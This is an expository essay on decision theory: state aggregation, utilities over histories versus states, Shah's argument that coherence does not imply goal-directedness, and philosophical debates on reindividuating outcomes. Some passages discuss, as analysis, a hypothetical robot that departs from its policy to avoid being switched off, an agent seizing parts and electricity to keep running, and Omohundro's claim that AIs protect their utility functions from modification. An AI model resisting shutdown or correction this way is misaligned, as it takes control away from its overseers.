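# State aggregation and whether agents can be represented as having utility over states

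## What does it mean to have a utility over states rather than histories?

State aggregation is a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. It groups situations together and treats each group as a single state, which reduces a problem with an enormous number of possible histories to one with a few states.

The same grouping matters in decision theory. Decision theorists often describe an agent (anything that takes actions) by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest number on average. How informative this description is depends on what counts as an outcome. If every complete history of what the agent saw and did is a separate outcome, some utility function fits any behaviour, since it can assign 1 to doing what the agent does and 0 to anything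 else. If the outcomes are states, many histories have to share a number, and there may be no utility function that ranks the agent's behaviour above the alternatives.

### Agents, environments and histories

A set-up general enough for this question comes from Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*. Time runs in cycles. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation o and a reward r, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action a. The history at time t is the whole record up to that point:

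h = o₁r₁a₁ o₂r₂a₂ … oₜrₜ

A history is a sequence of observations and actions, where rewards can count as part of the observations. A policy is a rule that gives an action after every history. A policy can also be random, but Hutter uses only deterministic policies, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. The environment gives a probability for each next observation and reward, and these probabilities may depend on anything in the history, however long ago it happened.

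The agent's aim in this set-up is a high discounted sum of future rewards, r + γr′ + γ²r″ and so on, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With a small γ, distant rewards hardly count. Two functions then measure how well an agent could do. V*(h) is the best expected discounted sum that any policy can reach after history h. Q*(h, a) is the best it can reach after h if it takes action a first. They depend on each other:

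Q*(h, a) = Σ P(o′r′ | h, a) · [r′ + γV*(h′)]

V*(h) = the largest Q*(h, a) over all actions a

Here h′ is the history h followed by the action a, the next observation o′ and the next reward r′, and the sum runs over every possible o′ and r′. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* after every history. Because h′ is always longer than h, the recursion never returns to an earlier history. No history occurs twice, so, as Hutter points out, a learner cannot estimate anything by counting how often it has been in the same history before.

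### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a robot can be in one of two rooms, A and B. In each cycle it observes which room it is in, then either stays or moves to the other room. Its reward for the cycle is 1 if it is in B after acting and 0 if it is in A, and the discount factor γ is ½. A robot in A does best by moving to B and staying there, which gives a total discounted reward of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. So in A, V* and Q* for moving are both 2. If the robot instead stays in A for one cycle and then moves to B for good, it gets 0 now and half of 2 later, so Q* for staying is 1. In B, Q* is 2 for staying and 1 for moving.

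The robot in the running example instead chooses "move" after every history. The example doesn't specify what reward it receives, or whether it receives one. This reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem. Hutter starts from an environment that supplies rewards and looks for the best policy, whereas here we start from the policy and look for a reward or utility that would make it the best.

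### Feature maps and partitions

A feature map, written φ, assigns each history to a state. Choosing a φ divides all histories into non-overlapping classes, one for each state, and Hutter treats the map and the partition as equivalent. A state in this sense can describe the past as well as the present. For example, "the robot has visited B an even number of times" is a class of histories, just as "the robot is in A" is.

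Here are all the histories the robot could have in its first three time steps if it starts in A, under two feature maps.

| Time | History | Current room | Current and previous room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A, just started |
| 2 | A, stay, A | A | A, from A |
| 2 | A, move, B | B | B, from A |
| 3 | A, stay, A, stay, A | A | A, from A |
| 3 | A, stay, A, move, B | B | B, from A |
| 3 | A, move, B, stay, B | B | B, from B |
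| 3 | A, move, B, move, A | A | A, from B |

The current-room map puts these seven histories into two classes, and the map that includes the previous room puts them into five. The five-class partition is finer because any two histories that share a class in it also share a class in the current-room partition, but the converse does not hold. The finest possible partition gives every history its own class, and the coarsest puts them all in one. The number of histories doubles with every step, so by time 21 there are more than a million (2²⁰), but still only two rooms.

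The robot that always moves produces only three of the rows above, in this order: "A", "A, move, B", and "A, move, B, move, A". Its states on the coarser map are A, B, A, and on the finer map it never enters a state in which the current and previous rooms match.

A function of histories is φ-uniform if it takes the same value on all histories that φ maps to the same state. In the example where the robot is rewarded for being in B, both V* and Q* are φ-uniform when φ maps each history to the robot's current room. The robot's prospects from A are worth 2 however it got there.

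Grouping histories can also discard information needed to predict what comes next, which a state is traditionally required to keep. The grouped process is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and so are the same for every history in a class. Room-to-room movement meets this condition, since the next room follows from the current room and the action. Hutter describes classical physics as approximately second-order Markov, which means that prediction requires two successive snapshots, since a single photograph of a ball in flight does not show which way it is going. For a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, a running count of past results is enough. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy requires only the position on the board.

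### The ladder from histories to final states

Utilities can depend on more or less of a history. The most general are utilities over action-observation histories, which may score any two complete histories differently. Suppose that the door between the rooms sometimes jams. A robot that pushes at a jammed door observes room A again, just as it would have if it had stayed put. A utility over action-observation histories can still assign a higher score to pushing, because the two histories contain different actions.

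One rung down are utilities over observation histories, and there this preference is impossible. Both records read "A, A", so both get the same score. (If the door never jams, the sequence of rooms gives away every action, and moving down this rung costs nothing. How much a coarser partition rules out depends on the environment as well as on the partition.)

At this level, an agent can still have any ranking of room sequences. A robot starting in A might rank A, B, B first, A, A, A second and A, B, A last, because B is worth the trip only for a long stay. At the next level, each state has a score, and the utility of a history is the discounted sum of the scores along it. If rooms A and B have scores R(A) and R(B) and the discount factor is γ, the utility of A, B, A minus that of A, A, A is γ(R(B) − R(A)). The utility of A, B, B minus that of A, A, A is (γ + γ²)(R(B) − R(A)). For any γ above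 zero, these two differences have the same sign, so if two cycles in B are better than none, one cycle in B is also better than none. The robot's ranking therefore can't be represented at this level, at least while its states are just the two rooms.

In the narrowest sense, a utility over states depends only on the final state of a history. The histories A, A, A and A, B, A both end in A, so they must have the same utility, and the detour through B is neither good nor bad.

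A utility that depends only on the final room is not strictly a special case of a sum of scores for rooms, because the sum counts the room in every cycle and the final-state utility ignores all but the last. It becomes a special case if the state also records whether the process has ended, since the score can then be zero until the end and take any value at that point.

### Three kinds of utility over states, and a policy

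People use the phrase "utility over states" to mean at least three things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

A final-state utility scores the state in which a process ends. Chess is scored this way, as a win, draw or loss. This kind of utility applies only to processes that end, and the two-room robot keeps running unless something stops it.

A state reward, R(s), gives a score for being in a state, and the scores add up over time, usually with discounting. The score at each moment is φ-uniform, but the total generally isn't. For example, the current-room map puts the histories A, A, A and A, B, A in the same class because both end in A, although their totals differ whenever the two rooms have different scores. An agent with a state reward can therefore be sensitive to its path, though only through which states it visits and when.

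A state-action reward, R(s,a), can also depend on what the agent does in the state. It can penalize the robot for using battery power to move, or reward it for pushing at the door even when the door is jammed. This makes it much more permissive than a state reward on the same states, so anyone who claims that an agent "has a utility over states" should say which they mean. Recording the latest action in the state, a form of state augmentation, turns a state-action reward into a state reward, but the states are then no longer the ones the claim was about.

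A state-based policy is a rule for acting, so unlike all of these, it assigns no value to anything. A policy is state-based if it is φ-uniform, meaning that the agent acts the same way after all histories in a class. "Always move" is state-based for every φ, since it never varies. Now suppose a robot stays once in each room before moving on. It stays after the history "A" and moves after "A, stay, A", although the current room is the same in both cases, so its policy is not state-based on the current-room map. The policy is state-based on the finer map, where the robot can stay if it has just started or just changed rooms and move otherwise.

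We can't safely infer a utility over states from a state-based policy, or the reverse. A policy that depends only on the current room may not be optimal for any nontrivial reward on rooms. And if R(A) equals R(B), every policy does equally well, including policies that depend on the time or the robot's whole history.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

The best-known reason for describing agents by utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* lists von Neumann and Morgenstern among those who treat these probabilities as objective chances, as with dice, rather than as degrees of belief.

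The theorem has four assumptions. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is as good as the second. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.

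If preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates how preferences determine these utilities. Someone choosing a holiday destination prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility ¾. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but once those two values are fixed, her preferences determine the others.

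The theorem starts from an agent's preferences and derives a utility function that summarizes them. It does not require the agent to calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts economists who take preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice with most philosophers and decision theorists, who take them to be judgments that explain choices. In the case of the two-room robot, we see only the choices.

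The four assumptions don't specify what counts as an outcome, so whoever applies the theorem has to choose the set of outcomes first. If the outcomes are the two rooms, the agent can prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent, and because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, its utility function tells us nothing more. If the outcomes are the four histories that the robot could have by time 3, there are 24 ways to rank them without ties, and preferences over lotteries allow further differences within each ranking. The theorem holds in both cases. It gives no reason to think that the utility of a history is a sum of scores for the states along it, which is a further assumption about the agent.

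We can replace "does the robot care about rooms?" with more exact questions. Are there scores for A and B that make constant movement better than every other policy, rather than tied with many others? If not, would it help to include the previous room in the state? And if some choice of states yields a reward that fits, does the robot want what that reward measures, or does it simply follow the rule "move"?

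## Can every policy be described as maximizing a utility over histories?

It can, provided the utility may score any two complete histories differently, and the proof takes only a few lines. The version that people usually cite is by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an essay from 2018. Take any deterministic policy π and score each step as follows:

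U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not

This is the indicator utility of π. The utility of a complete history is the sum of the scores along it.

Suppose every run lasts n steps. Each step scores at most 1, so a history scores at most n. An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, whatever the environment does, so it always scores n. An agent that might depart from π has a lower expected score, because any step at which it departs scores 0 and later steps can't make up for it. If the process never ends, the same proof works with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, and an agent is sure of reaching it only if it always acts as π does.

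With γ = ½, the robot that always moves gets a total of 2 from its own indicator utility. Under the same utility, a robot that stays only in the first cycle gets 1, and one that stays only in the third gets 1¾.

The proof doesn't rely on any facts about the rooms or the policy, so even a robot that moves only in prime-numbered cycles maximizes its own indicator utility. But the utility must depend on actions. Pushing at a jammed door and staying put produce the same observations, so a utility over observations alone can't assign a higher value to pushing.

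Shah notes that the construction predates his essay and points to a passage by Leike, Krueger and colleagues in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed to train a model of what a user wants and let an agent learn from the rewards this model gives, so they needed some reason to think that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. They argue that if H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all stay within H with probability 1. Their example, which they call trivial, rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H.

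(Strictly, some policy must be certain to stay within H. If H contains only histories in which a coin lands heads, it is not empty, but no reward will make the coin land heads.)

If H contains exactly those histories in which every action agrees with π, this reward closely resembles Shah's utility. Leike and colleagues don't claim it is useful in practice. They ask whether a reward model could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly.

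### When the process can end early

An agent that leaves this H can never get back in, so it loses all later reward, whereas under Shah's utility an agent that departs from π can score 1 again at the next step. A coauthor of the 2018 paper pointed this out in a comment on Shah's essay. If the process can end early, an agent with Shah's utility may do better by departing from π once and surviving to collect more points.

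Suppose the robot starts in room A and has at most three cycles. Someone in room B will switch it off if it comes in during the first cycle. If it stays in A for that cycle, the person leaves, and the robot can stay or move in each of the remaining two cycles. The policy "always move" takes it into B in the first cycle, so its run ends after one step. Here are the undiscounted totals for everything the robot could do, under Shah's utility and two alternatives.

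| What the robot does | 1 for each step that agrees with "always move" | The same, but 0 at every step after a departure | 0 for agreeing, −1 for departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, and is off after one step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays, then moves twice | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Stays, then moves once and stays once | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Stays three times | 0 | 0 | −3 |

In the first column, utility is highest for staying once and then moving twice, so "always move" does not maximize the utility function that was supposed to fit it.

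The second column is the correction that the paper's author proposed. To see that it works in general, we can compare an agent that follows π with one that departs from it at some point. Until the departure, both have the same chance of every history and the same scores. At the departure, the first agent scores 1, while the second scores 0 then and at every later step. The argument holds regardless of how or when the process ends.

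The third column adapts a result from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which proves that any policy π in an MDP is optimal under some reward. The reward is 0 for actions that π might take and −1 for all others. The same reward works for histories if each history is treated as a separate state. An agent that follows π gets 0, the highest possible total. Using rewards of 1 and 0 instead would rank policies the same way when all runs are equally long, but could otherwise reward an agent for prolonging the run.

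Steep discounting also solves the problem. In the example, staying first and then moving twice is worth γ + γ², which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.62. For any discount factor below ½, a point now is worth more than a point at each later step combined, so Shah's original utility works even if the process can end.

These remedies differ in which actions they favor after a mistake. Suppose a fault makes the robot stay in the first cycle. Under the corrected utility, everything it does from then on scores 0, so moving is no better than staying. Under the penalty version, or with steep discounting, moving is still best. A policy also specifies actions after histories that it would never produce, and the corrected utility does not constrain those actions.

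### Randomized policies and lotteries

Suppose that in each cycle the robot moves with probability 0.7 and stays with probability 0.3. If we penalize only the actions that the robot's policy never takes, we penalize nothing, so every policy is optimal, including the robot's.

No other utility over histories can make the 70:30 policy uniquely best. The expected utility of a randomized policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So some deterministic policy always does at least as well. We can avoid this problem by recording the source of randomness in the history. Suppose the robot sees a random number from 1 to 10 before each action and moves when the number is 7 or less. Its policy is then deterministic on these longer histories, and the indicator utility for that policy gives it a higher expected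 utility than any policy that would act differently.

Randomness in the environment does not cause the same problem, because an agent that follows π agrees with π whatever it observes. Shah answers the concern that describing every policy this way leaves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with no content. He replies that most of the theorem's assumptions are about lotteries, so they don't apply in a deterministic world where we only see what the agent does. The only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and we can always meet it by ranking the history the agent chose above the alternatives.

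Lotteries do restrict an agent if we know its preferences between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from such preferences, treating a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories. An agent's policy and its environment determine one such distribution for each history length. One policy is at least as good as another in that environment if, at every length from some length onwards, its distribution is at least as good as the other's.

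Preferences like these can conflict with every utility function. Suppose the robot chooses the room sequence A, B, B over A, A, A when it can have either for certain. We then offer it two lotteries. Both give a 50% chance of A, B, A, and the remaining 50% is A, B, B in the first lottery and A, A, A in the second. The robot picks the second. Its choice between the certain sequences requires A, B, B to have the higher utility, but its choice between the lotteries requires A, A, A to have the higher utility, because the half that the lotteries share cancels out. The two choices violate independence, so no utility function over room sequences fits both.

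But we get this contradiction only if we leave the offer out of the history. If the robot observes the odds before it chooses, then "A, B, B after an offer of certainty" and "A, B, B after an offer of even odds" are different histories, so they can have different utilities. The indicator utility then fits both choices.

### The twitching robot

Shah was criticizing an argument about advanced AI that starts from coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarizes these as holding that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, at least any that humans could notice. So it would look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and many people think expected utility maximizers are dangerous.

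Shah accepts that such an agent would look like an expected utility maximizer, but denies that we can learn anything about its goals from this. One of his counterexamples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes its indicator utility, and there is no particular way to exploit it, yet it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything. Since all behaviour maximizes some utility and not all behaviour is goal-directed, we can't infer that an agent has goals just because it maximizes some expected utility. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls this argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

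Much depends on what "goal-directed" means. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah deliberately leaves it as a fuzzy intuition, which Grace, who disagrees with him, takes to cover things like behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources. She also reconstructs his argument so that it doesn't depend on the word's meaning: not all behaviour is a dire threat to humanity, so a notion of goal-directedness that is consistent with any behaviour can't imply that AI is dangerous.

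The twitching robot need not be dangerous. It could be just a random number generator wired to some motors. It twitches until it breaks, and by the corrected utility it has then done as well as it could. An agent that wanted to twitch as many times as possible might well seize spare parts and electricity to keep itself running, because it could no longer twitch if it broke down. Such an agent has the uncorrected utility in a process that can end early. Like the robot in the three-cycle example, it may stop doing what the policy prescribes so that it can do more of it later.

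Shah thinks that a twitching robot like this could in principle be intelligent, so limiting the argument to intelligent systems would not rule it out. Part of the robot might predict the future very accurately and work out how to bring about different outcomes, without this having any effect on the twitching. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and no theorem about utility functions implies it. He also expects that an agent which explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes its expected value would usually be goal-directed.

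Shah applies the same reasoning to the worry that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the others, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the error leads only to a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense for utility functions that are wrong about a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. He considers these a very particular subset of all utility functions, and one that leads to goal-directed behaviour.

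### What coherence arguments assume

A reviewer on the forum where Shah's essay appeared accepted his mathematics and agreed that "this agent maximizes expected utility" is vacuous without further constraints, but doubted that Shah had identified the claim his opponents were making. The essay responds partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long used coherence arguments. As the reviewer interprets him, Yudkowsky assumes that an agent has goals and argues that it must then maximize expected utility, which makes expected utility the right mathematical model for such agents. The reviewer sees a separate reason to study them, which is that the ability to make sophisticated long-term plans for changing the physical world is goal-directed almost by definition.

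If this interpretation is right, the twitching robot is not a counterexample, because coherence arguments were never about things like it. Shah reads the argument in Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* the same way. The paper argues that AI systems will turn their goals into utility functions and protect those functions from modification, but it begins by defining an AI as a system that has goals.

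This reply defends coherence arguments but narrows their scope. If they apply only to agents with goals, they are no evidence that a future AI system will have goals. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how people train the system. The reviewer concluded from Shah's observation that researchers should look for assumptions better suited to studying goal-directed behaviour.

Shah sees a problem with both of the usual choices of what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories, the theorem allows too much, because each history can have any utility. If outcomes are snapshots of the world, the theorem rules out more, but a utility over snapshots can't capture everything that people care about. For example, a night watchman is supposed to keep walking from room to room, but a snapshot only shows him in one room. Shah also sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility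 would depend only on snapshots. Philosophers have looked for a definition in between, under which two histories count as different outcomes only if the difference between them meets some further condition.

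## Which differences between histories may count as different outcomes?

Philosophers know this problem from a simpler case, in which someone chooses between two things at a time. Suppose she takes X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If she prefers what she takes, her preferences are cyclic and so violate transitivity. No utility function fits them, because X would need a higher utility than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

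She can escape by splitting X into two outcomes, "X when Y was available" and "X when Z was available". Her ranking, from best to worst, is then:

X when Y was available, Y, Z, X when Z was available

Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit all three choices. The philosopher John Broome calls this repair reindividuation. It means choosing a finer partition that records what else the person could have had. Filipović (2024) works through it in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

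Unfortunately, the repair works for any choices at all. If the description of every outcome includes the other available options, no outcome ever appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict and transitivity rules out nothing. The indicator utility does the same thing by including the whole history in each outcome's description.

Still, splitting an outcome sometimes seems right. Broome describes Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest likes a big apple best and a small apple least, but politely takes the small apple when those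 are the two desserts. Filipović adds Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen.

| Person | Choices | Ranking after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, mountaineering over home | Home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice |
| Guest | Big apple over orange, orange over small apple, small apple over big apple | Big apple (leaving the orange), orange, small apple, big apple (leaving the small one) |
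| Herb | Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, Volkswagen over Fiat | Fiat (instead of Renault), Renault, Volkswagen, Fiat (instead of Volkswagen) |

Most people would excuse Maurice and the guest but not Herb. Yet the three sets of choices have the same form, so a test of consistency gives the same result for all three.

### Asking the person

Some philosophers think that rationality is only a matter of consistency. The view goes back to David Hume, who wrote that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. Moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself, although some combinations are. If we can make every combination consistent by redescribing the outcomes, then no combination counts as irrational either, which is awkward for their view.

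In "Rational Preference" (1996), James Dreier tries to save the moderate view by finding out how the person distinguishes outcomes. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all.

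Under Dreier's test, the way Maurice splits "home" reflects something he cares about if he has a further preference for "home when the alternative was Rome" over mountaineering. He could never act on this preference, because staying home when mountaineering is on offer means turning mountaineering down. He can only imagine the choice and report what he would prefer.

Mamou objects that people can fail the test even when they have a good explanation for their choices. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She prefers Rome to the mountains because she loves the city, but she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer "home when the alternative was Rome" to the mountains, so she fails the test. But she distinguishes between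 two versions of Rome, not of home, and a question about Rome would have shown this. Mamou accepts that Dreier could ask about every such pair, but finds it implausible that people must settle so many imaginary choices before they can count as rational.

Herb is a harder case for Dreier if he really does care which shares he turned down, because he then passes the test. Dreier could accept this, since Herb would then have an odd taste and want more than a high return. The test is also of little use for the two-room robot, because we know only what the robot does and the test requires a preference that no choice could reveal.

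### Broome's rule for merging histories

Broome's rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which Filipović quotes, is to separate two outcomes when some difference between them would justify a preference, and otherwise to count them as one. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Whether there is one doesn't depend on what the person reports. If it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could go mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier, and "home" is two outcomes. If Herb has no justifier, Fiat is one outcome whatever the alternative, and his preferences are circular.

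Under this rule, we start from the finest partition, in which every history has its own class, and merge two histories whenever nothing about them could justify preferring one to the other. A utility function on the resulting classes is φ-uniform by construction. Broome also offers a version that keeps such histories separate but requires the person to be indifferent between them. The two versions are equivalent for our purposes, because both require the two histories to have the same utility.

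To apply Broome's rule to the robot, we have to ask whether it could be rational to prefer the room sequence A, B, A to A, A, A. It could be if the robot is a night watchman, since a guard who patrols both rooms is more likely to catch a burglar. If there is no good reason to move, the rule treats the two sequences as the same outcome, and no utility function over outcomes can then favour moving. The rule therefore gives an answer only once we have decided what counts as a good reason.

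The rule puts values into what was supposed to be a theory of consistency, as Broome himself says. In a passage that Mamou quotes from *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) concludes that moderate Humeans must either allow any pattern of preferences or stop being Humeans. The examples partly support him, because Maurice's choices have the same form as Herb's, and any rule that separates them therefore has to consider either what the choices are about or what the people care about.

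Mamou defends the moderate Humean by separating decision theory from the question of how to describe an agent's options. Decision theory starts from a given description, which is assumed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he is described as having three possible outcomes, but not if he is described as having four. Decision theory can't determine which description is correct, so Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to settle that. This keeps values out of the axioms, but it means that nobody's choices can be shown to violate transitivity until someone has decided which outcomes count as different.

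Filipović objects that Broome's rule doesn't settle hard cases. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but if he stayed at home, he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to go and see some. Feeling silly makes "home" a different outcome only if it makes staying at home worse in a way that counts. That depends on whether Maurice can rationally distinguish outcomes by what he turned down, which is the question the rule was meant to settle. And if feeling silly does count, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity in only some domains.

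Small differences cause another problem if we want Broome's rule to produce states. Classes can't overlap, so if one history shares a class with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third must share a class too. One grain of sugar doesn't seem to justify preferring one cup of tea to another. But if we put each cup in the same class as a cup with one more grain, unsweetened tea ends up in the same class as syrup. To avoid this, we would have to say that a single grain can justify a preference.

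### Risks that are already in the past

The same disagreement arises when someone makes several choices in a row. A decision tree diagrams such a problem, with each branching point representing a choice or a chance event. Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) uses decision trees to argue for expected utility. His first premise is that only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, even if the trees branch differently. His second premise, consistency, is that what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead.

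We can apply these premises to the robot that violated independence. It preferred A, B, B to A, A, A when both were certain, but reversed that preference when each came with a 50% chance of A, B, A. Now suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads the robot gets A, B, A, and on tails it chooses between A, B, B and A, A, A.

Before the toss, the robot can achieve the same two lotteries as in the earlier choice. By Hammond's first premise, it should end up with the one it chose then, which means taking A, A, A after tails. After tails, however, the robot faces only a choice between two certain sequences. By the second premise, it should choose as it does when there is no coin, and take A, B, B. It can't do both, so its preferences conflict with Hammond's premises.

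Mark Machina replied in 1989 that people whose preferences violate independence need not ignore a risk just because it is over. In his example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. If only what lies ahead matters, he is right, and the same argument will apply each time he loses. The mother answers that he has had his chance. Her preference now depends on a risk that her son has already borne, so she can stick to her original plan.

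Hammond can accommodate the mother without giving up either premise. In his framework, anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the consequences, including regret, sunk costs and the decision process. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "the daughter gets the treat without a toss". The mother can prefer the first to the second, and no longer has a reason to toss again. Machina and Hammond describe the same behaviour by the mother, but Machina keeps the outcomes coarse and lets preferences depend on the past, whereas Hammond records the past in the outcomes, which is a form of state augmentation.

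We could defend the robot's choices in the same way. If "A, B, B after tails" is a different consequence from "A, B, B without a toss", its choices satisfy both premises. So Hammond's argument rules out the robot's behaviour only if the toss isn't part of the outcome. Under Broome's rule, that depends on whether a toss can justify a preference. A toss plausibly can when it gives two children an equal chance, but it is hard to see what preference it could justify for the robot.

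Preferences are separable if the value of what happens in one branch doesn't depend on what would have happened in the others. Expected utility theory requires separability, and the best argument for this requirement is that agents who violate it sometimes make a series of choices that leaves them badly off by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that this doesn't show irrationality if attitudes to uncertain prospects are among the agent's ends. The mother wants her children to have a fair chance, so by her own standards she loses nothing when she refuses to toss again.

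### Which moral theories maximize something

Moral philosophers disagree in a similar way about whole theories. Consequentialism holds that an action is right if it has the best outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to consequentialize a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that consequentialism gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the rival. The usual method, which Dreier described in 1993, is to count whatever the rival theory considers relevant as part of an action's consequences. For example, if the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

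It may seem that this method could never fail, but Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it can. Brown's outcomes are entire possible worlds, which is about as fine as outcomes can be. He restricts the ranking instead. A single complete ranking of worlds has to give the right verdict for every agent and every set of alternatives. Such a ranking exists if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

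- Agent neutrality: for any set of worlds, the right choices are the same for every agent.
- No moral dilemmas: every set contains at least one right choice.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some set, y is never right in a set that contains x.

These conditions rule out circles like the one between X, Y and Z. Suppose that under some theory only X is right when the options are X and Y, only Y when they are Y and Z, and only Z when they are Z and X. If all three are available, then by dominance X makes Y wrong, Y makes Z wrong, and Z makes X wrong. No option is right, so the situation is a moral dilemma, which the second condition rules out.

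Many familiar theories violate at least one of the conditions. Suppose a theory forbids each person to violate anyone's rights, even to prevent others from doing so. Given a choice between a world where only you violate a right and a world where only I do, the theory requires you to choose the second and me to choose the first, so it is not agent-neutral. A theory with several absolute prohibitions creates a dilemma if someone can't avoid violating one of them.

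Dominance is less intuitive, but it rules out theories on which an option is right if its outcome is good enough. In Brown's example of such a theory, an option is right if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Here are the results for two sets of three worlds, which differ only in the third world.

| World | Total well-being | Verdict if the third world has 120 | Verdict if the third world has 60 |
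|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Right | Right |
| Second | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| Third | 120 or 60 | Right | Wrong |

When the third world has 120, an option needs at least 96 to be right. The first world meets this threshold and the second does not, so by dominance the second should be wrong whenever the first is available. But when the third world has only 60, the threshold drops to 80 and the second world is also right, so no fixed ranking of worlds is consistent with both sets of verdicts.

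We could relax the restriction by letting the ranking vary. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a version in which value can differ between agents and times. An absolute ban on lying then becomes, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Brown rejects rankings that vary with the agent or with the set of alternatives. He thinks consequentialism requires one thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize. If value is relative to agents, many rankings fit a theory equally well, because no verdict depends on how one agent's outcomes compare with another's.

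Brown's proof also assumes that the same world can be available to different agents. He concedes that this is unrealistic, and that agent neutrality would rule out nothing if no two agents could choose the same world. Dominance seems to have the same problem, because a complete description of a world would presumably include what else the agent could have done, just as "X when Y was available" does. If so, no world belongs to two different sets of alternatives, and dominance never applies. So even a theorem about entire worlds has content only if we treat some worlds as the same.

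Brown thinks the limits on consequentializing are good for consequentialism. If every moral theory could count as consequentialist, the claim that we ought to maximize the good would have no content.

### Outcomes that an optimizer might care about

One commenter on the forum where Shah's essay appeared proposed a way to choose outcomes that doesn't require a view about rationality or morality. The proposal starts from the informal coherence argument that an optimization process that produces an agent, such as evolution or training, will tend to correct behaviour that is clearly a loss by the process's own standards. The outcomes should therefore reflect the differences between histories that might matter by those standards.

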